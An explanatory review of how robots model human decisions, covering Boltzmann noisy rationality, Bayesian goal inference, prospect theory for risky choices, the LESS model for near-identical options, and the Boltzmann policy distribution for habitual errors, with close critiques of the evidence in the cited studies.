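# How robots should model human error and adaptation to machine partners

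## The standard model: people choose well, with some noise

In robotics, a human model is a rule that links what a person wants to what they do. A robot that works around people relies on one because its best action often depends on theirs. The most common model treats people as good but imperfect decision-makers. It assumes that they usually choose the best available option and that their errors are random, with a single number setting how often they err. Real people also make systematic mistakes and change their behavior as they get used to a machine, so researchers have proposed richer models, many of which change only part of the standard one.

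### Two uses and a few terms

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) describes two uses for a human model. The first is predicting what people will do from what they want. For example, if a delivery robot knows that a pedestrian is heading for the bus stop, it can predict where she will step next and keep clear. The second is inferring what people want from what they do. The two uses support each other. If a car infers that a driver is slowing down because he wants the next exit, it can predict his lane change.

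Both uses need a description of the person's circumstances, and the usual one is the Markov decision process. It has four parts: a set of situations, the actions available to the person in each, the chance that a given action leads from one situation to another, and a reward, which is a number for how good an outcome is for the person. The robot may know the reward or may have to infer it. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the roads around Pittsburgh this way, with more than 300,000 road segments as the situations and 900,000 transitions at intersections as the actions. Their rewards were all negative, because driving any stretch of road takes time, uses fuel or causes stress.

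A trajectory is one complete sequence of situations and actions, such as one walk to work, and its reward is the sum of the rewards along the way. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It covers situations the person may never reach, so two people can follow different policies and still produce the same trajectory.

### The formula

Noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality in much of the literature, makes the probability of an action grow exponentially with its reward:

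P(action) = exp(β × reward of that action) ÷ (the sum of exp(β × reward) over all available actions)

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The division makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter, β, sets how noisy the person's choices are. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the choices get closer to perfect. A negative β would describe someone who seeks out the worst option.

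If the rewards of two routes to work differ by 2, the probability of choosing each route is the same whether the rewards are 5 and 3 or 102 and 100. Only the difference affects the probabilities.

| β | Chance of the better route | Average reward lost per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

Doubling every reward and halving β would not change the middle column. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, concludes that observed choices can determine only the product of β and the scale of the rewards. A claim that people have a β of 1 is therefore meaningless without specified units of reward, and values of β from two studies are comparable only if the studies measured reward on the same scale.

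Most actions, such as a left turn, matter for what they lead to, so in a task with many steps the modeller replaces the action's own reward with the total reward the person can expect if they take it and then choose well. Alternatively, the modeller can apply the formula once, to whole trajectories, which can give different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good paths, where one splits off at the first fork and the other two separate later. The formula gives each path a third of the probability when applied to whole trajectories, but when applied at each fork it gives a half to the path that splits off first and a quarter to each of the others. Applying it at each fork could therefore make a slightly worse path more likely than the best one just because it has fewer forks.

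### Where the formula came from

The model starts from the choice axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under this axiom, the relative odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. For example, if someone picks tea over coffee three times to one, adding juice may change how often they pick each, but the ratio stays three to one. It follows that each option has some positive desirability, and people choose it with probability equal to its share of the total. If desirability is the exponential of reward, Luce's rule becomes the formula above.

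Pitis rebuilds the argument for the exponential from two requirements: the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their rewards, and better options get higher probability. For any three options A, B and C, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C. Adding reward differences must therefore multiply the odds, and only an exponential function does that. At β = 1, a difference of 2 gives odds of about 7.4 to 1, and a difference of 4 gives 7.4 × 7.4, or about 55 to 1. The argument does not determine the value of β. Pitis offers the exponential rule as a standard for how an artificial agent ought to choose, whereas Luce meant to describe people.

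Ziebart and colleagues reached the same formula while working on a different problem. They wanted to infer drivers' preferences from recorded trips, a task known as reward inference or inverse reinforcement learning. Many rewards explain the same behaviour. If every road were worth zero, every route would be optimal. Many different mixtures of routes also match the same recorded totals of motorway miles and left turns. To resolve this ambiguity, they used the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out probability distribution that matches the recorded totals, because any other would assume a preference that the data don't support. In that distribution, the probability of a route is exponential in its reward.

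The researchers tested the model on taxi routes. GPS units in the cabs of 25 drivers recorded over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks, and the researchers described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of each type of road and number of hard right turns. They then used the fitted model to predict the most likely route for 7,403 trips that were not in its training data, given the start and destination. On average, the predicted route matched 79% of the distance that the driver had covered. Predicting the fastest route matched 72%, and a model that applied the exponential rule fork by fork matched 77%. Assuming that drivers take a quick route to their destination was therefore enough to predict most of the distance, and learned preferences with a noise model added five to seven percentage points.

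*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the entropy argument a more psychological reading. It starts from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. If the robot knows only how far a person falls short of the best reward on average, the most spread-out distribution with that shortfall is again the Boltzmann distribution, and each shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. The last column of the table above shows this shortfall for the two routes, where someone who loses 0.24 per trip has a β of 1.

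Economists and psychologists use the same rule under other names. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that every logistic regression on discrete-choice data assumes it, and that neuroscientists call it "softmax". Many lines of reasoning lead to this formula, which is a good reason to try it first. But that convergence is a mathematical fact and only weak evidence about people, who may not satisfy the premises of those arguments.

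### Working out a goal from behaviour

Suppose a robot watches someone leave home and considers two destinations equally likely, the office and the station. At the first junction, left is better by 2 for someone going to the office, and right is better by 2 for someone going to the station. The robot assumes that β is 1 and sees the person turn left.

The robot uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal. It multiplies the goal's prior probability by the probability of the observed action under that goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 for the office and 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06 for the station. Dividing 0.44 by the sum, 0.50, gives the office a probability of 0.88. If a second junction has the same stakes and the person turns left again, that probability rises to 0.98.

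The robot can use the same numbers to predict the person's next turn. Before the first junction, it gives a left turn an even chance. After the person turns left there, the chance of another left turn is 0.79, because the person is probably going to the office and would then turn left with probability 0.88. The 0.79 also includes the small chance that the person is going to the station and makes two mistakes in a row.

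The robot's conclusions depend heavily on β. With β at 0.5, the same two turns would raise the office's probability to 0.73 and then 0.88. With β at zero, the probabilities would never change, because random behaviour carries no information about goals. Jeon and colleagues note that a very large β turns each choice into a hard constraint, and the robot discards every reward under which some other option would have been better. A single mistake by the person can then rule out the true reward. Designers have often picked β by hand, but the robot can also keep updating it to track how uncertain it is about its own model.

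Ziebart and colleagues ran this calculation on the Pittsburgh roads, using only the first part of a trip to infer which of five destinations the driver was heading for. In one case the driver has headed west. That would be a very inefficient start towards any of the three eastern destinations, so their probability drops sharply, and the two western ones divide the rest mainly according to how common each destination was beforehand. When the unknown is a whole reward function, the principle is the same, but the sums run over every possible reward and trajectory. Bobu and colleagues, like many others, use a finite sample of each instead.

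### Why it became popular

In the 2019 talk *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, Dragan argued that assuming people choose well reduces how much a robot has to learn. Human behaviour makes up a small fraction of all possible policies, and a learner that starts with no idea which fraction needs a great deal of data to find it. If the designer assumes that people have intentions and pursue them fairly well, most of the policy follows from the reward, which may consist of only a handful of numbers.

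The model transfers to new settings for the same reason. A driver who dislikes hard left turns in one city will probably dislike them in the next, and a robot that has learned this can apply it to roads where it has no recordings. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, add that the goal of many useful tasks is clear from the start. The robot can then begin with no human data and learn whatever remains, such as which object a person is reaching for, during the task.

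Then there is the range of behaviour that one formula can interpret. A person may demonstrate a task, compare two attempts by the robot, push its arm aside or switch it off, and these look like different kinds of evidence. Jeon and colleagues treat each of them as a choice. Their recipe asks for the options that the person had and for the robot behaviour that each option amounts to:

- In a demonstration the person chose one trajectory from all possible trajectories.
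- In a comparison there were two options, both in plain view.
- A correction is a choice among all the pushes that the person could have given, and each push bends the robot's planned path into a different one.
- Switching off is a choice between the path that the robot was about to follow and the same path cut short, with the robot standing still from then on.

The formula then gives the probability of the choice under any candidate reward, and Bayes' rule combines the evidence by multiplying these probabilities. In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues found that the robot learned most from demonstrations at first and more from comparisons later, once only fine distinctions remained. The simulated people never erred, so the result concerns how much each kind of feedback could convey at best. Jeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot has to guess which options a demonstrator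 had in mind, and that a wrong guess can lead it to infer the wrong reward.

The formula is most widely used for comparisons. With two options, it becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to train language models on people's preferences between answers. In 2026, Pitis still calls the Boltzmann form the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard model of human decision-making.

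Behaviour cloning, the main alternative, trains a model to copy recorded human actions without assuming anything about people's goals. It can reproduce any quirk in the recordings, but it needs many recordings from a given setting and may fail in a new one.

### What the model takes for granted

The economy comes from four assumptions about people.

For any β above zero, the model assigns higher probabilities to better options, so worse mistakes are less likely. It can represent a person who often fails to choose the best option, but not one who prefers a worse option to a better one, as people sometimes do when risk is involved.

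The standard model assumes that a person's errors are independent over time, which isn't true of habits. Laidlaw and Dragan show that under this model, once the robot knows the reward and the present situation, the person's earlier actions don't help it predict the next one. This is why the two left turns in the example counted as two separate pieces of evidence.

The standard model assumes that the person knows how the world works. Usually, a planner with correct knowledge of the surroundings computes how good each action is, and the formula adds noise to the result. The modeled person therefore has an accurate map, knows what every control does and can think as far ahead as the task requires. A person who plans well with an outdated map may look careless to a robot that uses this model.

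In the standard model, the person's reward, β and the policy that follows from them stay fixed, no matter how long the person works with the robot or what it does. In practice, people who work beside a machine learn what it does and adjust.

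## Errors about risk and similar options

Noisy rationality makes the best option the most likely choice for any positive β. The formula also ignores similarity between options, because it weights each one by its reward alone. But when outcomes are uncertain, a majority of people may choose the option with the lower average reward, and when several options are nearly identical, people tend to treat them more like a single option. Two papers at a human–robot interaction conference in March 2020 each documented one of these failures of the model and proposed a fix.

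### A safe tower and a risky one

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) had people work with a robot arm to stack five cups into a tower. The stable tower took more effort to build, never fell and earned 20 points. The unstable tower was quicker to build and earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time and then earned nothing. It therefore earned 0.2 × 105 = 21 points on average, one more than the stable tower.

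If the reward is the number of points, noisy rationality gives

P(stable) = exp(20β) ÷ (exp(20β) + exp(21β)) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(β))

When β is zero, exp(β) is 1 and the probability is 0.5. Any positive β makes exp(β) larger than 1 and the probability smaller than 0.5; at β = 1 it is 0.27. If β differs between people, or drifts from trial to trial in one person, the overall share is still at most 0.5, because it is an average of probabilities that are each at most 0.5.

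In the laboratory, participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The same team reported 84% for preliminary studies in a Stanford AI Lab blog post. A negative β of about −1.1 would reproduce the 75%, but it would also imply that people prefer 10 points to 100 when both are certain, which they do not. When one option was far better on average, respondents to a related driving survey by Kwon and colleagues chose it 93% of the time.

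### Cumulative prospect theory

Kwon and colleagues kept the exponential rule but applied it to a distorted reward. They took the distortion from cumulative prospect theory, a description of choice under risk that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. One part of the theory turns each outcome R into a felt value:

v(R) = R^a if R is zero or more

v(R) = −λ × (−R)^b if R is below zero

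When the exponents a and b are below 1, the step from 100 to 105 points feels smaller than the step from 0 to 5. The number λ measures loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ, so a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain.

The other part turns the probability p of an outcome into a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

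At γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. At γ = 0.61, the median estimate for gains, a 5% chance gets a weight of 0.13, a 20% chance 0.26 and a 95% chance 0.79, so rare outcomes count for too much and near-certain ones for too little. Losses use the same formula, with a median estimate of 0.69. If an action has several possible gains, the weight of each is w(the chance of doing at least that well) minus w(the chance of doing better), which is where "cumulative" comes from. The felt reward of an action is the sum of each outcome's value times its weight, and the noisy-rationality formula turns these felt rewards into the probability of choosing each action.

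For the two towers the calculation comes out like this:

| Value exponent | Weight on the 20% chance | Unstable tower | Stable tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (points as they are) | 0.20 | 21.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.88 | 0.20 | 12.0 | 14.0 |
| 0.88 | 0.26 | 15.7 | 14.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 2.7 | 4.5 |

The two distortions have opposite effects. The flatter value curve reduces the perceived value of 105 points, which favours the stable tower, but the inflated 20% chance favours the unstable one. With both parameters at their textbook median values, the unstable tower scores higher, 15.7 to 14.0, so prospect theory gets this choice wrong at every β, just as the standard model does. If γ stays at 0.61, the stable tower scores higher only when the exponent is below about 0.81.

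The theory is consistent with caution here but does not predict it, and different parameter values can produce the same degree of caution. An exponent of 0.5 with a β of 0.61 gives a 0.75 probability of choosing the stable tower, but so does an exponent of 0.7 with a β of 0.81, so one observed percentage cannot distinguish between them. The full model has six parameters, while the standard one has only β. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with little data could overfit, or tune the model to accidents in the data.

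Probability weighting isn't needed to explain the choice of the stable cup tower. With accurate probabilities, raising the points to any exponent below about 0.97 gives the stable tower the higher expected utility. Ordinary expected utility theory already allows each additional gain to count for less. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) notes that the first million euros feels like a bigger gain than the second. A robot could explain this one choice with the standard formula by using the square root of the points as the reward.

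### How well the risk-aware model did

For the driving survey, Kwon and colleagues recruited 30 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Respondents imagined reaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. They would get a $500 ticket if they ran a red light and owe a late fee if they stopped. The researchers varied the chance of the light turning red (5% or 95%), how much respondents knew about that chance, and whether they had eight seconds or unlimited time to decide.

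Most people stopped in every condition. Stopping was the better choice when the chance of a $500 ticket was 95%, but not when it was 5%, because the ticket then costs $25 on average, less than the $30 late fee for stopping. Prospect theory can explain why people still stopped at 5%. With the median parameters for losses, a 5% chance of a $500 ticket feels as bad as a certain fee of about $41, so a driver would pay the $30 to avoid it.

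The researchers scored the models by the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between the predicted and actual shares of each choice, so lower is better. The risk-aware model scored −5.7 and noisy rationality −3.3. The two did about equally well in the 95% condition, and the risk-aware model's advantage came from the 5% condition.

A second survey asked 50 people to choose between the towers after watching ten videos, in which all five stable towers stayed up but only one of the five unstable towers did. The scores were −8.7 and −1.3. Since 84% of people chose the same tower, predicting an even split would score about −1.4, and that is the best prediction noisy rationality can make for this choice.

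In both surveys, the researchers scored the models on the same answers they had used to set the parameters, so the scores show how well the models fit those answers, not how well they predict new ones. A model with six parameters should be able to fit a single percentage closely. The significance tests add little evidence. The test for the tower survey has 29 degrees of freedom although 50 people answered, so its sample size appears to be the number of parameter sets the researchers sampled (30), which they could have increased. In a follow-up simulation, the risk-aware model also fitted invented drivers who ran the light when it was 95% likely to turn red. Kwon and colleagues present this as a strength, but if the model can fit both reckless and timid drivers, its fit to the timid ones is only weak evidence for it.

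In a more demanding experiment in the appendix, seventeen people each played two maze games. They could see the rewards on two versions of the map but did not know which version they were on, only that one had a 95% chance and the other 5%. The researchers fitted each player's parameters on one game and tested them on the other, and the risk-aware model explained the new moves better (p < 0.05).

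Twelve players chose a 5% chance of 25 points over a certain 2, although the gamble was worth only 1.25 on average. Fifteen chose a safe 0.9 points, with a 5% chance of another 0.1, over 1.6 points with a 5% chance of losing 10, although the second option was worth more on average. At least ten people must have made both choices, seeking risk in the first and avoiding it in the second. A value curve that flattens as gains grow cannot explain the first choice, because it makes 25 points feel less than 12.5 times as valuable as 2. Overweighting rare outcomes can explain it, and Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters predict both choices if one treats each as a single gamble. The players had only two minutes per game, though, so rushed arithmetic may explain some of these choices.

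The laboratory study tested whether a robot with a better model of people is a better partner. Ten people from Stanford, six of whom had worked with the robot before, did ten practice trials and then built one tower with each version of the robot. The noisy-rationality version expected people to build the unstable tower, so it reached for the cup they wanted and had to replan. With the risk-aware version, people finished sooner (t = 2.89) and the arm travelled less far (t = 2.24), which the researchers took as a sign of safety. They report both differences as significant, although the second is just below the 2.26 that a two-sided test requires with ten people. Participants also rated the risk-aware robot as more efficient, but their preference for working with it was only marginal.

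This is good evidence that predicting the wrong tower makes the robot's plans conflict with the person's. It is weaker evidence for prospect theory, because a robot that only counted how often people built each tower would also have reached for the right cup. Both versions of the robot also knew the points and the odds in advance, which a robot in a kitchen would have to learn.

### Risk-aware models since 2025

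Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, studied the question in physical contact. Ten people held a robot's handle and had half a second to reach a target. The robot either helped them forward or pushed them to the left, and a screen showed the chance of a push, from 10% to 90%. Before each reach, participants could relax or brace to the right. Bracing took effort but protected them against a push.

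Five people braced almost regardless of the odds of a push. One of them said they trusted the robot less than themselves. The other five braced more often as a push became more likely. They typically braced on fewer than 10% of trials when the chance of a push was 10%, and more than half of them overreacted when it was high. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a distorted perception of probability, broadly in line with prospect theory, but the textbook pattern is the opposite, with people overweighting small probabilities.

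The distortion may not exist, because a sensible person would not match the rate of bracing to the rate of pushes. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth −1 and the effort of bracing is C. Bracing then yields 1 − C, and relaxing yields 1 − 2p on average, where p is the chance of a push, so bracing is better by 2p − C. With accurate probabilities, a C of 1.2 and a β of 5, a person would brace less than 1% of the time when the chance of a push is 10%, and about 95% of the time when it is 90%.

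Lin and colleagues fitted both prospect theory and a logistic regression, and the two curves looked alike. Noisy rationality predicts a bracing probability of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β(2p − C))), which is a logistic regression on p. So for the five people who responded to the odds, noisy rationality with a personal cost of effort did about as well as prospect theory. The researchers don't claim that prospect theory is the best model for this setting, and they report that its fitted weighting parameters changed substantially with the starting values of the fit.

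If people differ this much, a robot would have to estimate each partner's attitude to risk. In *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, Smith and Zhang (2025) built an agent that uses prospect theory to make this estimate while it works with a partner. In simulation, it coordinated better with risk-sensitive partners than an agent that assumed a rational partner did.

The additional parameters can also make a learner perform worse, as Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, using a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians. Artificial users compared pairs of robot actions, and a learner estimated their preferences from these comparisons. A learner that estimated the parameters of prospect theory chose better actions than one that assumed expected utility when the users followed prospect theory, but worse actions when they followed expected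 utility. Tung and colleagues attribute the worse result to needless flexibility, which makes learning less efficient. The choice between the learners therefore depends on how real people behave around robots, and Tung and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

### When options are near-copies

A commuter likes the train and the red bus equally and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one. Noisy rationality now gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the train's share falls from a half to a third. One would expect the commuter to keep taking the train half the time and split the other half between the two buses. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) extends the example to show that the train's share under noisy rationality goes to zero as the number of identical buses grows.

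No β can prevent this. If n options all have the same reward R, each has the probability

exp(βR) ÷ (n × exp(βR)) = 1 ÷ n

and β cancels. The failure lies in Luce's axiom, which keeps the odds between two options fixed whatever else is available. Pitis gives a current version in which a language model chooses among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The formula puts 91% of the probability on the paraphrases.

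Bobu and colleagues point out that robots constantly encounter near-copies of the same option. Paths through space form a continuum, and almost every path has neighbours that differ from it by a centimetre. There are many ways to cross an open floor and few ways to squeeze between two chairs, so a noisy-rationality model will predict that a person favours the open floor even if the person is indifferent.

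Their model, LESS (for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), divides each trajectory's desirability by the density of similar ones:

P(trajectory) = (exp(β × reward) ÷ density) ÷ (the sum of exp(β × reward) ÷ density over all trajectories)

The density of a trajectory is its total similarity to all available trajectories, including itself. Similarity is greatest when two trajectories have the same features, such as length or distance from an obstacle, and falls along a bell curve as the features diverge. A bandwidth, fitted to a sample of trajectories, sets how quickly it falls. If one route goes left and three nearly identical routes go right, the left route has a density of 1 and each right-hand route has a density of 3. If the rewards are equal, the weights are 1, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓, so the left route keeps its probability of one half.

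### Testing LESS on people

Bobu and colleagues first measured whether people preferred left or right, before adding similar routes to one side. In this control trial, 40 people on Mechanical Turk chose a route around an obstacle on a grid. The two good routes, one on each side, were mirror images, and 47.5% of people went left. Another 37 people saw the same grid with two more routes on the right, each with the same length and number of turns as the original right-hand route.

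Under noisy rationality, the odds of choosing the left route over any one right-hand route stay at the control level, about 0.9 to 1. With three routes on the right, the predicted share for the left is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 3), or 0.23. LESS treats the three right-hand routes as one and again predicts 0.475. In the experiment, 15 of the 37 people (0.41) went left. Noisy rationality would have predicted that share only if about 68% of the control group had gone left.

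The researchers found a significant difference from noisy rationality but not from LESS. However, they treated the 47.5% as exact in their test, although it comes from only 40 people. With sampling error in both groups included, the gap from noisy rationality has a p-value of about 0.08. The experiment did not establish that LESS is right either, because the equivalence test rules out only errors larger than about 16 percentage points in the share going left. People also favoured one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicted, perhaps because they cared about something like distance from the obstacle.

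The observed share lies between the two predictions, and LESS could match it by treating the right-hand routes as similar but not identical. If each of these routes had a density of 2.3, LESS would predict 0.41, as though the three routes counted as 1.3 options. This is reasonable because the routes were visibly different, but adjusting the bandwidth can move the prediction anywhere from 0.23 to 0.475, so a stronger test would fix the bandwidth from the features before anyone chose.

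Bobu and colleagues also tried LESS on a robot arm. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a coffee mug, for example keeping it away from a laptop. To infer what a person wanted, the robot compared the demonstration with a random sample of possible trajectories, so the result could depend on which trajectories were sampled. In the laptop task, LESS produced more consistent inferences than noisy rationality with samples of 10 to 100 trajectories, but the difference disappeared at 300. When the robot pooled all twelve demonstrations, noisy rationality was more consistent. The researchers could not measure the accuracy of either method because, with real people, they had no true reward to check against.

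The nested logit model, an older fix from economics, sorts options into groups and assumes that the person picks a group and then an option within it. Pitis recommends it for cases like the paraphrases. When all options have equal rewards, a group of n options is chosen as often as n^r ungrouped options would be, where r lies between 0 (copies count as one) and 1 (the standard model). An r of about 0.26 would reproduce the 0.41. The designer has to define the groups, which is easy for buses but hard for a continuum of arm movements. LESS doesn't require groups, but it does require the features that people use to judge similarity.

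Both repairs address only one way in which the available options affect a choice. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), whose own experiments concern an AI system, lists others that psychologists have found in people. In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when a new one makes it the middle choice. In the attraction effect, an option becomes more popular when a similar but clearly worse one is added. LESS predicts the opposite of the attraction effect, because the added option raises the density around the better one and so lowers its probability. If a robot offered someone a good route and a slightly worse variant of it, LESS would predict that the variant makes the person less likely to choose the good route, when it might well make them more likely to.

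### Letting β vary by situation

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposed a smaller change to the standard model. A driver may be precise on a familiar street and erratic at an unfamiliar roundabout, so β becomes a function of the situation:

P(trajectory) is proportional to exp(the sum of β(situation) × reward(situation) along the trajectory)

Lerner planned to compare this model with the standard one on recordings of people playing a cooperative cooking game but did not run those experiments. In one small simulated grid world, the method recovered the parameters of an artificial agent that followed the model exactly. Even in theory, the method needs several people who share a goal and differ in skill, because one person's behaviour reveals only the product of β and reward.

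The simplest version, with one β for each choice, fixes neither case. Choosing a tower is a single choice, so the model gives the stable tower a probability of at most 0.5 whatever the value of β. In the route experiment, β cancels if the rewards are equal. If the left route is slightly less attractive than the others, as the control trial suggests, a larger β lowers its share further below a quarter.

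Lerner's formula is more flexible than that because β multiplies each reward separately before the sum. Suppose one route earns 5 in a situation where β is 0.1 and another earns 3 where β is 1. Their scores are 0.5 and 3, so the worse route becomes more likely. Similarly, a low β for the moment when the unstable tower stands would shrink the 105 points and make the stable tower the more likely choice. But lowering β there is the same as lowering the points, so it changes what the model says the person wants, although β is meant to represent noise in their choices.

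Even this version cannot explain the route experiment. The original left and right routes cross the same squares in both trials, so β(situation) takes the same values along them, and the odds of choosing one over the other stay the same as in the control trial. The formula could predict that more people stay on the left only if it treated the two added routes as unattractive, although they were as short as the first and had no more turns. The trials differed in the number of similar routes, and β(situation) does not depend on that number.

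## Errors that a person repeats

Even when β depends on the situation, each choice is still an independent random draw. A modeled driver with a low β at a roundabout sometimes takes the wrong exit, at random. But a person who takes a poor route on Monday will often take it again on Tuesday, out of habit or because they never looked for a better one. Such an error is systematic, meaning that it recurs in a pattern and does not average out. A repeated mistake should be easier for a robot to predict than a random one, but noisy rationality cannot represent the repetition.

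### Four days on the slower route

Laidlaw and Dragan illustrate the problem with a commuter who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B has the highest reward because it is the shortest, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. The robot is given the reward and cannot revise it. On the fifth day, noisy rationality still predicts route B with high confidence, as it did on the first.

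This happens because the past cancels out of the calculation. Under noisy rationality, the probability of a whole history is a product with one factor for each action and one for each change in the world that follows. To predict the next action, the robot divides the probability of the history including that action by the probability of the history so far. Every earlier factor appears in both and disappears. For the commuter this gives

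P(A on day 5, given A on days 1 to 4) = P(A)⁵ ÷ P(A)⁴ = P(A)

Letting the robot learn β from the four days helps little. The robot would infer that the commuter is careless and lower β, which moves the predicted probability of each of the three routes towards one third. B is more likely than A at every positive β, so the predicted probability of A can never reach one half.

A robot that could revise the reward would conclude that the commuter likes route A and predict the fifth day correctly. Laidlaw and Dragan assume the robot can't do this, to isolate the case where the goal is clear and the person makes consistent errors in pursuing it. They attribute this consistency to causes such as fixed biases, muscle memory and limited capacity for computation.

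### A distribution over policies

Their alternative, the Boltzmann policy distribution, applies the exponential rule to whole policies:

P(policy) is proportional to exp(β × the expected total reward of the policy)

The person in effect draws one policy at the start, from a distribution that favours good policies, and then keeps to it. The draw can still produce a mediocre policy, and the person then repeats its flaws every day. The robot uses the distribution as its prior and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action.

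Suppose the robot considers only three policies, each a habit of taking one route. Someone with a habit follows it 90% of the time and takes each of the other routes 5% of the time. The prior probabilities are 0.3 for habit A, 0.6 for B and 0.1 for C. The formula gives these values if β times the expected total reward is 0.69 higher for B than for A, and 1.79 higher for B than for C. On the first day, the probability of route A is

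0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.305

If the commuter takes A, the probability of habit A rises to 0.27 ÷ 0.305 = 0.885. The predicted probability of taking A on the second day is then 0.885 × 0.9 + 0.115 × 0.05 = 0.80. The table continues the calculation for a commuter who takes A every day and compares the results with those of a noisy-rationality model that starts with the same prediction.

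| Day | Probability of habit A | Prediction of route A | Noisy rationality's prediction of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 4 | above 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 5 | above 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.31 |

The prediction levels off at 0.90 because even a commuter with a firm habit departs from it one day in ten.

Before the robot has seen any of the commuter's choices, the two models give the same forecast for any single day but different forecasts for a sequence of days. The probability that the commuter takes the same route on all four days, whichever route it is, is 0.11 under noisy rationality and 0.66 under the habit model.

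The prior can give a habit that loses reward a very low probability, because it depends on a policy's total reward. If route A is worse than route B by 0.1 a day, β is 1 and the robot adds up reward over 100 days, the odds against habit A start at about 22,000 to 1. Each day the person takes route A multiplies the odds in favour of habit A by 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18, so four days are still enough to make it the more likely habit. With a daily loss of 1, it would take 35 days. Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that their model, like the standard one, may do badly with people who are far from optimal.

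### Computing the distribution

A real task allows infinitely many policies, so a robot cannot list them all as it could list three habits. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore approximate the distribution over policies with a neural network. The network takes the present situation and a latent vector, a list of random numbers that stays the same throughout an episode, and outputs the probability of each action. Each vector gives one policy, so drawing vectors at random gives a population of policies.

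In a small simulated orchard, where a person carries apples around an obstacle from a tree to a basket, the vector had two numbers. After training, one number controlled which side of the obstacle the person passed on the way to the tree, and the other controlled the side on the way back. The cooking game described below needed a vector of 1,000 numbers.

Training has to make the policies earn reward and also keep them varied. With reward alone, the network could ignore the vector and produce the best policy every time. The natural measure of variety is the entropy of the population, which is intractable to calculate, so a second network, the discriminator, helps to estimate it. The discriminator examines ten steps of a policy's behaviour and learns to give high scores to policies from the first network and low scores to policies from a random reference population. The first network then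 learns to maximise the average of

β × total reward − discriminator score

A policy therefore does well if it gets high reward and still resembles one picked at random. The researchers also chose to make most of the reference policies nearly always take the same action in a given situation, which makes past actions more informative about future ones.

The researchers drew 50,000 policies, let each play one episode, and trained a sequence model to predict every action from the ones before it. Because only the earlier actions indicate which policy is playing, a model that predicts well has in effect learned to apply Bayes' rule. They also tried estimating the latent vector explicitly, but that method used a cruder approximation and predicted real players less well. Both methods train without recordings of people, but the designer must supply the reward.

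### Predicting players in Overcooked

Micah Carroll and colleagues developed Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, into a test bed for cooperation between people and AI. Both players can see the whole kitchen. They fetch onions or tomatoes, put the right number in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then bring a dish and serve the soup for a shared reward. At each step a player can move, stay still or interact with an object. The players can often divide the work in several good ways, so each has to anticipate what the other will do.

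Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of people playing together in three kitchens. A game lasted about three minutes, or 1,200 steps, and the models predicted each action from the game so far. The researchers scored them by cross-entropy, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the action the player took. A lower score is better, and confident wrong predictions raise it the most.

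Noisy rationality predicted no better than random guessing in any of the kitchens. The Boltzmann policy distribution predicted nearly as well as behaviour cloning, which had learned from other recordings of people in the same kitchens. The researchers show players repeating the same inferior action in situations that came up several times in one game. The Boltzmann policy distribution's predictions shifted towards that action, while those of noisy rationality stayed wrong.

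The comparison with chance needs qualification. Most of the players' actions were "stay". The game ran at nearly seven steps a second, so many of these pauses probably reflect reaction time, which a model of a player who wants to serve soup quickly will not predict. When the researchers left the pauses out, noisy rationality did better, though still worse than the other two models. They also used a preset β of 10 instead of fitting it to the players. Since a β of zero means random guessing, a fitted β could have done at least as well as chance on the data used to fit it.

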